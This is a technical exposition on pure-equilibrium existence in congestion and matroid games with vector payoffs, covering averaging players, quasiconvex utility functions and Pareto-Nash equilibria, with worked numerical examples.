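A video gamer needs a fast response, which depends on the total delay along a route. Someone streaming a film needs bandwidth, which depends on the worst link. Feldotto and colleagues' paper on mixed objectives gives each resource r two costs, a latency ℓ_r and a bottleneck cost e_r, both of which never fall as more players use it. Player i pays

α_i × (sum of ℓ_r) + (1 − α_i) × (largest e_r), over the resources they use,

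where α_i, between 0 and 1, is the weight that player i puts on latency.

We have already seen one game of this type without a pure equilibrium. The next one is more surprising, because both players have α = ½ and the game is a matroid game, a condition that rescued the guarantee when players had private costs. Player 1 can use any three of resources 1 to 6, and player 2 any two of resources 4 to 7. With x users, the costs are:

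| Resource | Latency | Bottleneck cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 200x |
| 4 and 5 | 20x | 50x |
| 6 | 8x | 80x |
| 7 | 0 | 160x |

Each player has only two choices that can be best. If player 1 uses any of the first three resources, the bottleneck cost is at least 200, so player 1 might as well use all three and avoid latency. Otherwise player 1 uses resources 4, 5 and 6. Player 2 uses either resources 4 and 5 or resources 6 and 7.

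| | Player 2 uses 4 and 5 | Player 2 uses 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses 1, 2 and 3** | 100, 45 | 100, 84 |
| **Player 1 uses 4, 5 and 6** | 94, 90 | 108, 88 |

From the top left, player 1 switches to cut their cost from 100 to 94. Player 2 then switches to cut theirs from 90 to 88, player 1 switches back to cut theirs from 108 to 100, and player 2 switches back to cut theirs from 84 to 45.

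The matroid condition usually helps because a player who can gain at all can gain by swapping one resource, but that fails here. When player 1 uses resources 4, 5 and 6, player 2's cost for using 4 and 5 is 90. Swapping in resource 6 raises it to 108, and swapping in resource 7 raises it to 100. Switching to both 6 and 7 lowers it to 88, because the bottleneck of 160 counts only once.

Feldotto and colleagues used this game to prove that deciding whether a matroid game with these mixed costs has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard, even if all players have the same α. They start from the problem of finding k points in a network with no two linked. Each point becomes a player, and another player joins resource 7 exactly when no such set of k points exists. The extra load then starts the four-step cycle.

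Approximate equilibria are also harder to guarantee than with L_p norms. In one game with ten players and linear costs, some player can always cut their cost to a third of its current value. The general bounds improve as the game gets closer to an ordinary one. As before, d is the largest number of resources in a strategy.

| Restriction on the game | Factor within which an approximate equilibrium exists |
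|---|---|
| Matroid game | d |
| All players have the same α | d |
| ℓ_r = e_r for every resource | √d |
| Same α, and ℓ_r = e_r for every resource | d / (α(d − 1) + 1) |

With α = ½, the last factor is 2d/(d + 1), which is always below 2.

### When each player picks one resource

A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is still guaranteed with a nonlinear function if each player uses a single resource and all players share the same function. Everyone using a resource then has the same cost vector, which depends only on the number of users, and the function turns it into the same number. The result is an ordinary congestion game. The function need not be increasing or continuous, and costs may fall as more players use a resource.

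For example, each of the three drivers can take the short road, where those on it split a €12 toll, or the ring road, which takes 32 minutes and €2 of fuel. Suppose each driver wants to minimise a score equal to the larger of the trip's minutes and five times its cost in euros. The short road scores 60 for a lone driver (5 × 12), 30 each for two (5 × 6) and 30 each for three (their minutes), while the ring road scores 32. Rosenthal's sum for 0, 1, 2 and 3 drivers on the short road is 96, 124, 122 and 120. All three on the ring road is an equilibrium, and so is all three on the short road, because a driver who switched alone would have a higher score in either case.

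If the players have different functions, a pure equilibrium still exists by Milchtaich's theorem on player-specific costs, provided each function is increasing and no objective improves with more users. The theorem also covers players who share a function but have different unavoidable costs, since the cost of a resource then differs between players. The mixed objectives of the gamer and the streamer are another special case, and Feldotto and colleagues show that a sequence of best replies can cycle there too.

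### Monotone rules in matroid games

Suppose a player needs any three machines from a list of ten, and each machine has a single cost. The three cheapest machines are the best choice whether the player cares about the sum, the maximum or any other combination that never falls when a cost rises. The same holds whenever the player's allowed sets are the bases of a matroid. In a set with the lowest total cost, the cheapest resource then costs no more than the cheapest in any other allowed set, the second cheapest no more than the second cheapest, and so on.

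Feldotto and colleagues use this in their paper on complementarities to prove that a matroid game has a pure equilibrium even if each player combines costs by a different rule, as long as a higher cost never makes a player better off under their rule. By Rosenthal's theorem, a pure equilibrium exists when every player adds up costs. At that equilibrium, each player's set is also best under their own rule. Every matroid game therefore has a pure equilibrium when players use different L_p norms.

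The guarantee can fail if worsening one component of a player's payoff can improve the combined payoff. Suppose two people each start two jobs at the same time, and each wants their own two jobs to finish as close together as possible. Person 1's first job takes two hours and person 2's takes one. Each runs their second job on one of two identical machines, and it takes one hour if they have the machine to themselves and two if they share it. Person 1 wants to share a machine and person 2 wants to be alone, so there is no pure equilibrium.

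A shared rule that sometimes rewards higher costs can still guarantee a pure equilibrium in matroid games if it is weakly monotone. Takazawa calls a rule weakly monotone if replacing one cost with another never helps in one list and hurts in another. Adding up each cost's distance from a target of five hours is such a rule, since replacing seven hours with six always helps. The gap between two jobs' lengths is not, because whether a change helps depends on how long the other job takes. Feldotto and colleagues had proved the guarantee, and they also showed that for any shared rule without this property, we can build a two-player matroid game with no pure equilibrium.

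Takazawa extended the guarantee to costs that depend on which players use a resource, including players of different sizes. All strategies must use the same number of resources, and an extra user must never make a resource better under the rule. The proof shows that a player who can gain can do so by swapping one resource for another. It then lists the resources from worst to best, using the number of users to break ties, and shows that the list improves with each such swap.

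These theorems require a single number for each resource. In the game with the four-step cycle, latency and bottleneck cost rank the resources differently, so it is unclear which resources are best. Feldotto and colleagues proved that a matroid game with mixed objectives has a pure equilibrium if each player cares only about latency or only about the bottleneck. They proved the same if the bottleneck cost is the same nondecreasing function of latency on every resource. In both cases each player has one ranking of the resources. Takazawa showed that the first result still holds when latencies and bottleneck costs also differ between players.

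For vector payoffs, the guarantee therefore depends on whether players combine the objectives on each resource or only in their totals. If each player converts the minutes and euros on each resource into one number and adds up the results, a matroid game still has a pure equilibrium, even if players use different increasing functions, as long as no objective improves when more players use a resource. If players add up minutes and euros separately and apply a nonlinear function to the totals, the guarantee can fail.

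To see this, take two slow resources, t1 and t2, which each take 10 minutes alone and 11 if shared, and two paid ones, m1 and m2, which each cost €10 alone and €11 if shared. Player 1 picks one of t1 and m2, and one of t2 and m1. Player 2 picks one of t1 and m1, and one of t2 and m2. Each player's options are the bases of a matroid. As in the first example, player 1 also pays a fixed €3, player 2 also waits a fixed 3 minutes, and each wants to minimise x² + y².

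Taking two slow resources or two paid ones costs a player at least 20² + 3² = 409, while taking one of each never costs more than 296. Each player therefore takes one slow and one paid resource, which leaves them two sensible options.

| | Player 2 uses t1 and m2 | Player 2 uses t2 and m1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 uses t1 and m1** | 290, 296 | 296, 290 |
| **Player 1 uses t2 and m2** | 296, 290 | 290, 296 |

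In the top left cell, the players share t1. Player 1's totals are 11 minutes and €13, whose squares sum to 121 + 169 = 290, and player 2's are 14 minutes and €10, whose squares sum to 196 + 100 = 296. Player 2 gains by switching, after which they share m1, and player 1 then switches, after which they share t2. No cell is an equilibrium, although both players use the same function, all costs rise with use, and each objective alone is a matroid congestion game.

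## Does the guarantee survive when players value their average payoffs?

Every guarantee for the scalarised game applies directly to players who maximise expected utility. If players instead care about the utility of their average payoffs, the game may have fewer pure equilibria, depending on the shape of their utility functions.

The two criteria can differ only when some player randomises. If nobody does, each player receives the same payoff vector every time, so the average is that vector and both criteria assign it the same utility.

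Suppose the others keep their actions fixed, and player i's m actions would give the payoff vectors x₁, …, x_m. If player i plays these actions with probabilities λ₁, …, λ_m, the two criteria give

- expected utility: λ₁u(x₁) + … + λ_m u(x_m);
- utility of the average: u(λ₁x₁ + … + λ_m x_m).

The expected utility of a mixed action is a weighted average of the utilities of the pure actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If a player who maximises expected utility cannot gain by switching actions, they cannot gain by mixing either. A player who instead values their average payoff vector can reach any weighted average of their actions' payoff vectors by mixing. With two vectors, that is the whole line segment between them. A pure profile is an equilibrium for such players only if none of them can gain by switching or mixing.

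The larger set includes the original vectors, so every pure equilibrium for averaging players is also a pure equilibrium of the scalarised game, as Ropke and colleagues proved for arbitrary utility functions. Averaging can remove pure equilibria but cannot add any, so the games without a pure equilibrium in the sections on private weights and nonlinear functions have none for averaging players either.

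### Utility functions that never reward mixing

If a player's utility function is quasiconvex, no mixture beats the best single action. For two payoff vectors, this is the definition of quasiconvexity. A mixture of three vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃ is also a mixture of x₃ and some point y on the segment between x₁ and x₂. The utility of y is at most the larger of u(x₁) and u(x₂), so the utility of the whole mixture is at most the largest of the three utilities. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of vectors.

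When every player has a quasiconvex utility function, the pure equilibria for averaging players are therefore exactly those of the scalarised game. The functions need not be continuous or increasing. Ropke and colleagues concluded that if scalarising a vector-payoff game with quasiconvex utility functions produces a game in a class that always has a pure equilibrium, the original game has one for averaging players too. They cited Rosenthal's 1973 paper as an example of such a guarantee.

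Linear functions are quasiconvex, so everything in the sections on weighted sums carries over, including the results for players with private weights. Some nonlinear functions are also quasiconvex, such as the larger of two payoffs, the sum of their squares, or their ratio. Suppose a taxi driver wants the highest income per hour over the month, and earns €120 in a six-hour day shift or €250 in a ten-hour night shift. Day shifts pay €20 an hour and night shifts €25. Working equal numbers of both brings in €370 for every 16 hours, or about €23 an hour, and every other mixture also falls between €20 and €25.

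If a player minimises a function f of their costs, their utility is −f, which is quasiconvex only if f is quasiconcave. Minimising x² + y², as players did in several earlier examples, doesn't qualify, because balanced costs have a lower sum of squares than lopsided costs with the same total.

Minimising the larger of two costs doesn't qualify either. The three drivers who scored each trip by the larger of its minutes and five times its cost in euros had two pure equilibria, one with everyone on the ring road and one with everyone on the short road.

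A driver who scores their average time and cost would leave the first equilibrium, where each trip takes 32 minutes and costs €2. A lone driver on the short road needs 10 minutes and pays €12, so taking it on 30% of days gives averages of 25.4 minutes and €5, which lowers the driver's score from 32 to 25.4. The second remains an equilibrium, because any day on the ring road would raise the driver's average time above 30 minutes.

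### When only some players average

Real populations may contain both kinds of player. Ropke and colleagues call this a blended setting and define an equilibrium as a profile in which no player can do better by their own criterion by changing only their own strategy.

Each player has their own equilibrium condition, so the results above apply player by player. A pure equilibrium among averaging players remains one if some of them switch to expected utility, and every pure equilibrium of a game that blends the two kinds of player is also one of the scalarised game. If all the utility functions are quasiconvex, the pure equilibria are the same whichever criterion each player uses. For a particular blend to match the scalarised game, only the averaging players' functions have to be quasiconvex, since expected-utility players never gain by mixing when they can't gain by switching to another pure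 strategy.

Even one player who averages their payoffs can remove every pure equilibrium. In an example from the same paper, two residents share a small gym, and each either runs or lifts weights. Each payoff is a vector of gains in cardiovascular health and strength, with the neighbour's vector listed first.

| | Athlete runs | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour runs** | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
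| **Neighbour lifts** | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

The neighbour comes only now and then and maximises the expected value of p₁² + p₂. Running gives the neighbour 17 or 26, and lifting gives 5 or 4, so the neighbour always runs. The athlete's utility is p₁ × p₂, which is 4 for either activity when the neighbour runs. If the athlete also maximised expected utility, both outcomes where the neighbour runs would be pure equilibria. But the athlete follows a long-term training plan and maximises the utility of the average payoffs. Doing each activity half the time gives an average of (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25. In the only equilibrium, the neighbour runs and the athlete does each activity with equal probability.

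### A congestion game that loses its equilibrium

Ropke and colleagues also showed that the theorem fails without quasiconvexity. In their two-player game, both players always receive the same payoff vector and have the same utility function,

u(p₁, p₂) = 0.1 × p₁ + max(0, p₁) × max(0, p₂).

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | (1, 0), utility 0.1 | (0, 1), utility 0 |
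| **Player 1 plays B** | (0, 1), utility 0 | (−10, 0), utility −1 |

The scalarised game has common interests, so it is equivalent to one of Rosenthal's congestion games. It is also symmetric with two actions, and A is better than B whatever the other player does, so its only equilibrium is (A, A).

Averaging players do not stay there. If the other player always plays A, someone who plays A with probability x receives the average vector (x, 1 − x). Its utility is

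0.1x + x(1 − x) = 1.1x − x²,

which is highest at x = 11/20. The mixture is worth 0.3025, while playing A all the time is worth 0.1. The profiles (A, B) and (B, A) fail for the same reason, because the player on B faces an opponent on A and can also reach 0.3025 by mixing. At (B, B), either player gains by switching to A. So averaging players have no pure equilibrium in this game.

The utility function is not quasiconvex, since it is worth 0.3 at (½, ½), the midpoint between (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it is worth 0.1 and 0. (At this step the paper misprints 0.1 as 0.05, which doesn't affect the argument.)

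The game does have mixed equilibria for averaging players, in which one player always plays A and the other plays A with probability 11/20. The first player has no reason to mix as well, because both would then sometimes play B and lose 10. Neither equilibrium is an equilibrium of the scalarised game, so the two criteria share no equilibrium.

### Why no weaker condition works

The guarantee also fails for any other utility function that isn't quasiconvex, in an even simpler game. If u is not quasiconvex, some mixture of two vectors x and y has higher utility than either vector. Give one player two actions, one paying x and the other paying y, and give everyone else a single action. In each objective, this is a congestion game with two resources whose payoffs never change. The scalarised game has a pure equilibrium in which the active player picks the better of the two vectors. But if that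 player applies u to average payoffs, they prefer the mixture to either action, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

A utility function therefore preserves pure equilibria for all payoffs if and only if it is quasiconvex. A particular game can still keep its pure equilibria under a utility function that isn't quasiconvex, if the vectors each player can reach include one that no mixture beats.

Many reasonable utility functions fail the condition. Rădulescu and colleagues mention players who need a minimum amount of one objective. Suppose a freelancer needs to average €100 a day and, once that is met, wants as much free time as possible. One kind of job pays €150 a day and leaves two free hours, and another pays €50 and leaves eight. Taking only the first kind gives two free hours a day, and taking only the second misses the target. Taking each half the time averages exactly €100 and five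 free hours a day.

### Three drivers and two utility functions

A game with vector payoffs can have pure equilibria with one utility function and none with another. Suppose three drivers each choose between road A, which offers scenery, and road B, which saves time. If n drivers use a road, each of them gets (4 − n, 0) on road A or (0, 4 − n) on road B, where the first entry is scenery and the second is time saved. Each objective alone gives a congestion game.

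The table shows each position a driver can be in, up to swapping the roads. The last two columns give the utility of staying, of switching, and of the best mixture for an averaging driver.

| Driver's position | Payoff if they stay | Payoff if they switch | Utility p₁² + p₂² | Utility p₁ × p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two on road A | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 4, 4, never above 4 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Alone on road B | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | 9, 1, never above 9 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
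| One of three on road A | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 1, 9, never above 9 | 0, 0, 0.75 |

With the utility function p₁² + p₂², two drivers on road A and one on road B is a pure equilibrium under both criteria. Each driver on road A gets 4 and would still get 4 after switching, while the driver on road B would fall from 9 to 1. The function is quasiconvex, so no driver gains by mixing either. Having all three drivers on one road is not an equilibrium, because any of them could raise their utility from 1 to 9 by switching.

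When utility is p₁ × p₂, every pure profile is worth 0 to every driver, because each road gives nothing in one objective. All eight pure profiles are therefore equilibria if all three drivers maximise expected utility. If even one is an averaging driver, none of the eight is an equilibrium, because that driver gains by mixing in every pure profile.

Suppose a driver averages a points on days they take road A and b points on days they take road B. If they take road A with probability x, their average vector is (ax, b(1 − x)), with utility ab × x(1 − x). Both a and b are at least 1, so the best choice is x = ½, whatever the others do. In the only equilibrium, all three drivers therefore take each road with probability ½, which gives each an average of (1, 1) and a utility of 1.

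### Can mixing restore an equilibrium?

Ropke and colleagues proved that players who value their average payoffs always have an equilibrium if all their utility functions are continuous and quasiconcave. The equilibrium may not be pure, as in the case of the three drivers with utility p₁ × p₂. The proof treats each mixed strategy as a single choice from a continuous set. While the others' strategies stay fixed, a player's average vector is linear in their own probabilities, so their utility is quasiconcave in those probabilities. It follows that if two mixtures are both best replies, so is every mixture between them. A version of Brouwer's theorem for sets of best replies then gives a profile in which everyone plays a best reply.

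Mixing does not restore the guarantee when the utility functions are quasiconvex. A function is strictly quasiconvex if its value at any mixture of two different points is below the larger of its values at those points. An averaging player with such a function mixes only between actions that give the same average vector. In the following game from the paper, both players have the strictly quasiconvex utility function p₁² + p₂².

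| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **Player 1 plays B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

The scalarised game is a form of Matching Pennies. Player 1 gets 4 if the actions match and 1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the reverse, so there is no pure equilibrium. If players maximise expected utility, there is a mixed equilibrium in which both toss fair coins and expect 2.5 each. If they value their average payoffs instead, there is no equilibrium at all. For either player, A gives a payoff only in the first objective and B only in the second, so the two average vectors are never equal and neither player is willing to mix. If both tossed fair coins, for example, player 1 would average (0.75, 0.75), with a utility of about 1.1, but could get 2.25 by always playing A.

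An equilibrium can also fail to exist when one player likes extremes and the other likes balance, even if both always receive the same vector. In a game that Rădulescu and colleagues call the (Im)balancing act, each player picks 0, 1 or 2, and both receive (4 − s, s), where s is the sum of their numbers. Each objective alone is a common-interest game. Player 1's utility is p₁² + p₂², and player 2's is p₁ × p₂.

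Whatever player 1 does, player 2 can make s average 2, which gives the balanced vector (2, 2). This is player 2's best outcome, so s must average 2 in any equilibrium, and player 1 then gets 8. But if player 2's number averages m, player 1 can pick 0 to make s average m, or pick 2 to make it average m + 2. At least one of these averages differs from 2, which gives player 1 more than 8. So the game has no equilibrium.

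*Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) shows why we can't expect a general existence theorem for averaging players. If a game's payoff vectors record which action each player chose, with a 1 for each chosen action and a 0 for every other, the average vector lists all the players' probabilities. A utility function of that vector can therefore be any function of everyone's mixed strategies. The paper uses this to turn any continuous game with convex strategy sets, in which players choose from a continuum such as a range of prices, into a game between averaging players. Each point a player could pick in the continuous game becomes a mixed strategy in the new one. Continuous games need not have an equilibrium in which every player picks a single point, so averaging players may have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies.

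The same paper restored existence by letting players use hierarchical strategies, which randomise over mixed strategies. In the two-action game without an equilibrium, each player could toss a coin on the first of the month and play the resulting action every day. If player 2 does this, player 1 gets either 4 or 1 for the month by sticking to one action, an average of 2.5. Playing A on a fraction x of the days is worth 2.5 × (x² + (1 − x)²), which is never more than 2.5. The same holds for player 2, so the monthly coin tosses are an equilibrium. An equilibrium in hierarchical strategies exists whenever the utility functions are continuous. This kind of equilibrium suits players who must commit to a strategy for a period, such as bidders who instruct an automated auctioneer in advance.

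### Players who violate expected utility

Economists had met the same problem in games with ordinary money payoffs. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, studied players who violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B also prefers a chance of A and otherwise C to the same chance of B and otherwise C. Averaging players generally violate it. For example, the commuter with utility p₁ × p₂ is indifferent between (0, 2) and (2, 0) but strictly prefers an equal mixture to either.

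Crawford allowed a player's preferences to be any smooth function of the outcome probabilities, and noted that the outcomes can be vectors. The average vector is linear in the probabilities, so a player who applies a quasiconvex utility function to it has preferences that are quasiconvex in the probabilities.

In Crawford's counterexample, each player has only two actions. Player 2 pays player 1 an amount a if both choose their first action, b if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Both amounts are positive, and both players prefer more money. The game has no pure equilibrium, so both players would have to mix in any equilibrium. But if a and b differ, a player's two actions always lead to different lotteries, and a player with strictly quasiconvex preferences won't mix between different lotteries. The game therefore has no equilibrium if either player has such preferences.

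If a = b, both players tossing fair coins is an equilibrium whatever their preferences, because neither can then change the odds. Crawford argued that such exceptions are extremely rare. In *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010) similarly proved that almost all games have no mixed equilibrium when players have convex risk valuations, so these games have either a pure equilibrium or no equilibrium at all.

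Crawford restored existence by changing the definition of equilibrium. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player may choose a single action, and only the opponent is uncertain which one. Each player's belief must put probability only on strategies that are best replies for the other player. Such an equilibrium exists whenever preferences are continuous, and it coincides with Nash equilibrium when they are quasiconcave. In the two-action game above, which has no Nash equilibrium, each player believes that the other is equally likely to play A or B. Either action then gives an average of 1.5 in one objective and 0 in the other, so both are best replies.

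In Crawford's approach, unlike the monthly coin toss, uncertainty about the opponent enters the average before the player applies the utility function. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020) similarly distinguishes deliberate randomising from opponents' uncertainty for people who distort probabilities, and arrives at four notions of equilibrium.

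These are substitutes for a pure equilibrium and don't help find one. Where Rosenthal's guarantee applies, quasiconvex preferences preserve it. Chen and Neilson (1999), in *Pure-strategy Equilibria with Non-expected Utility Players*, had already extended a theorem on pure equilibria by replacing the assumption that preferences are linear in the probabilities with quasiconvexity.

One application is to drivers who dislike variance. *(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations* (2020) considers players who minimise valuations such as the expected cost plus γ times the variance, where γ > 0. We can treat such a player as an averaging player with two objectives, the cost and its square. If their averages are m₁ and m₂, the variance is m₂ − m₁², and the player minimises

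m₁ + γ(m₂ − m₁²).

This function is concave, so the corresponding utility function is quasiconvex. When nobody randomises, the variance is zero and each driver incurs only the cost itself. A congestion game with such drivers therefore has the same pure equilibria as one whose drivers care only about expected cost, and Rosenthal's theorem guarantees at least one.

Experiments with money lotteries give mixed evidence on whether real preferences are quasiconvex. Crawford reports that in a study by Coombs and Huang, 45% of observations were inconsistent with preferences that are linear in the probabilities. Of these, 59% fitted strict quasiconcavity and 41% strict quasiconvexity. Three later studies also found violations split about equally between the two.

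An argument for quasiconvexity, which Crawford credits to Kreps and Porteus, is that people often have to make other decisions before they know how things will turn out. Suppose a commuter collects p₁ points from a bus company and p₂ from a train company, and must choose in advance which company's points will count double. The commuter's utility is the larger of 2p₁ + p₂ and p₁ + 2p₂, which is convex. Two points from one company are worth 4 and one point from each is worth 3, so the commuter does better to stick to one company.

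### Random payoffs

The equivalence between the two criteria requires each pure profile to give a fixed payoff vector. If weather or accidents also affect the payoffs, players have random payoffs to average even when nobody mixes.

Suppose a player with the quasiconvex utility p₁² + p₂² can choose a risky action, which pays (2, 0) or (0, 2) with equal probability, or a safe one, which always pays (1.5, 0.5). The risky action has an expected utility of 4 and the safe one 2.5, so a player who maximises expected utility chooses the risky action. But the risky action's average payoff is (1, 1), which has a utility of 2, so a player who values average payoffs chooses the safe one. The pure equilibria therefore differ even though the utility is quasiconvex.

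We can repair the argument by scalarising each cell according to each player's criterion. An averaging player's payoff is the utility of the cell's average vector, and an expected-utility player's payoff is the average of the utilities. If the averaging players have quasiconvex utility functions, the resulting ordinary game has the same pure equilibria as the original. But the payoff table now depends on which players use which criterion, so the result no longer covers every blend at once. The scalarised game may also lose the structure that guaranteed a pure equilibrium.

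### Finding the pure equilibria

For fixed payoffs and quasiconvex utility functions, Ropke and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm. It applies each player's utility function to every payoff vector, then keeps the pure profiles in which no player gains by switching. This gives all the pure equilibria under either criterion and every blend of the two.

With three players and ten actions each, there are 1,000 profiles, each requiring at most 27 comparisons. Extra objectives add work only to the scalarising step, so checking the scalarised game is no harder with twenty objectives than with two. Any faster method for the scalarised game can replace the exhaustive check. For example, if the scalarised game is a congestion game, following profitable switches finds one equilibrium.

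For averaging players whose utility functions are not quasiconvex, the same list still contains every pure equilibrium, but some entries may not be equilibria. To test an entry, we have to maximise each averaging player's utility function over the mixtures of the vectors they can reach, and check that no mixture gives the player more than the entry does. In the two-action game where (A, A) failed, this meant maximising 1.1x − x². With more actions and a less regular function, the maximisation can be hard.

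*MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) mentions Ramo, Röpke's software framework of algorithms for solving vector-payoff games. The paper also notes that most research on decisions with several objectives and several players has assumed that each player's utility function is known. The algorithm above needs those functions as input.

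## What can be guaranteed when the utility functions are unknown?

Analysts often don't know the players' utility functions, but if they know that each player wants more of every objective, they can still identify some changes of strategy as clear improvements. One payoff vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high in every objective and higher in at least one, so (3, 2) dominates (3, 1) but not (1, 4). A Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can get a vector that dominates their current one by changing only their own strategy. With a single objective, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

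The concept of equilibrium for vector payoffs came out of military research. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, had opened the study of vector payoffs with the separate question of whether one player in a repeated game can force the average vector towards a chosen set. Later that year Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, defined the equilibrium. The journal version, Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, opens with a note by Fred Rigby on the problem behind it. His group was analysing a combat situation in which one side tried to delay the other's moving forces. Each pair of strategies led to a delay and to losses, and the group could not find out how many losses a given delay was worth. It solved the game for several arbitrary weightings instead, which Rigby called "a rather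 unsatisfactory expedient".

### Any strictly positive weights will do

Give each player i a strictly positive weight w_ik for each objective k, and let a be a pure equilibrium of the resulting scalarised game. Suppose some switch gave player i a vector that dominates their current one. The change Δu_i^k would then be at least zero in every objective and positive in one, so

Σ_k w_ik Δu_i^k > 0,

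and player i would gain from the switch in the scalarised game. That is impossible at an equilibrium, so a is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the vector-payoff game. The argument needs no linearity. As Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, notes, it works for any utility functions that rise whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. We can call such functions strictly increasing.

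If a player puts zero weight on some component of the payoff, the scalarised game may have an equilibrium in which that player accepts a dominated vector. For example, a player who puts no weight on money, the second component, is indifferent between (5, 0) and (5, 10), and so may accept (5, 0).

We can choose the weights, even if the players don't use them. If each objective has an exact potential, then so does the game scalarised with weight 1 on every objective. The scalarised game therefore has a pure equilibrium, which is also a pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium of the original game. So if every objective is a congestion game, a pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium exists however differently the players value the objectives. The same argument works for other classes of games that are closed under sums with shared positive weights, such as symmetric two-action games, or supermodular games whose actions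 have the same order in every objective.

### Potentials with several components

Patrone, Pusillo and Tijs (2007), in *Multicriteria games and potentials*, combine the separate potentials into one vector-valued function P. When a player switches strategy, their payoff vector and P must change by the same amount in every objective. They prove that a pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium exists by taking a profile that maximises P₁ + P₂, which weights the two objectives equally.

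The vector potential also gives the rest of the equilibria. Patrone and colleagues state that the game has the same Pareto-Nash equilibria as the common-interest game in which every player receives P. Ismaili later proved this for any number of objectives, showing that the pure Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the profiles from which no player can reach a dominating value of P by switching strategy alone. The table shows an example from the 2007 paper, with player 1's vector first.

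| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | (0, 3); (0, 5), P = (0, 3) | (4, 5); (1, 3), P = (1, 1) |
| **Player 1 plays B** | (0, 0); (1, 3), P = (0, 0) | (5, 5); (3, 4), P = (2, 1) |

From (A, D), player 1 can switch to B and raise P from (1, 1) to (2, 1). From (B, C), either player can switch and reach a value of P that dominates the current one. That leaves (A, C) and (B, D) as the Pareto-Nash equilibria.

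Of these two, (B, D) is more secure. Switching from it would give either player a dominated vector, so neither would switch under any strictly increasing utility function. At (A, C), player 2 could switch and get (1, 3) instead of (0, 5), and would do so if their utility were linear and weighted the first objective more than twice as heavily as the second.

*Classes of multiojectives games possessing Pareto equilibria* (Levaggi and Pusillo, 2017) extends the existence result to games with a weighted or an ordinal potential in each objective. When a player switches to a strategy with a dominating payoff vector, at least one of these potentials rises and none falls, so a sequence of such switches cannot return to its starting point.

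A game with vector payoffs can have a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, the weaker concept, even when its scalarised version has no pure Nash equilibrium. For example, the earlier objectives C and D each have a weighted potential, but their sum is Matching Pennies, which has no pure Nash equilibrium. Before the objectives are added, the first player's payoff vector is (3, −1) when the coins match and (−3, 1) when they differ, and neither vector dominates the other. The same is true of the second player's vectors, so all four pure profiles are Pareto-Nash equilibria.

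Generalised ordinal potentials for each objective do not guarantee a pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because a switch that leaves a player's payoff in one objective unchanged can lower that objective's potential. In the earlier split of Matching Pennies into one objective for each player's winnings, both objectives have such a potential. But from every pure strategy profile, one player can switch to a payoff vector that dominates their current one, so the game has no pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

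### An undominated action that no weights favour

Every pure equilibrium under strictly positive weights is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, but some pure Pareto-Nash equilibria are not equilibria under any linear weights. Suppose one player chooses among the vectors (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and nobody else has a choice. Neither of the first two dominates (1, 1), so choosing (1, 1) is a pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium. With weights w and 1 − w, the three vectors are worth 3w, 3 − 3w and 1. The larger of the first two values is always at least 1.5, so (1, 1) is never the best choice, and a search over linear weights would miss this equilibrium.

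A nonlinear utility function can favour (1, 1). With min(p₁, p₂) + 0.1 × (p₁ + p₂), that vector has utility 1.2 and the other two have 0.3 each. The same idea works for any pure Pareto-Nash equilibrium a of a finite game. For each player, the utility is the smallest difference between an objective and its value at a, plus ε times the sum of these differences. At a this is 0. Any different vector the player can reach by switching is lower in some objective, so its smallest difference is negative, and if ε is small enough the utility is negative too. The pure Pareto-Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the profiles that are pure equilibria of the scalarised game for some choice of strictly increasing utility functions. Ismaili credits Wierzbicki with a 1995 characterisation that uses functions of this type, known as augmented Tchebycheff norms, but adds that they have too many parameters for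 a practical algorithm.

If players can mix strategies, tossing a coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives an average payoff of (1.5, 1.5), which dominates (1, 1). A player who applies their utility function to average payoffs will therefore leave (1, 1), whatever strictly increasing function they have.

If players can mix and compare average vectors, the reverse direction also holds. With the others' strategies fixed, the averages a player can reach form a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and each undominated point is best for some strictly positive weights. Shapley used this to show that the mixed Pareto-Nash equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the games scalarised with strictly positive weights, which may differ between players.

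This usually leaves a great many equilibria. Rigby pointed out that with two players and K + 1 objectives, the equilibria form a family with 2K parameters, which matches the K free weights per player. Bürgin (2020), in *Distribution-Valued Games*, plotted 10,000 equilibria for each of several random two-player games with three actions per player, and every game had equilibria far apart from one another.

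### Two definitions that disagree

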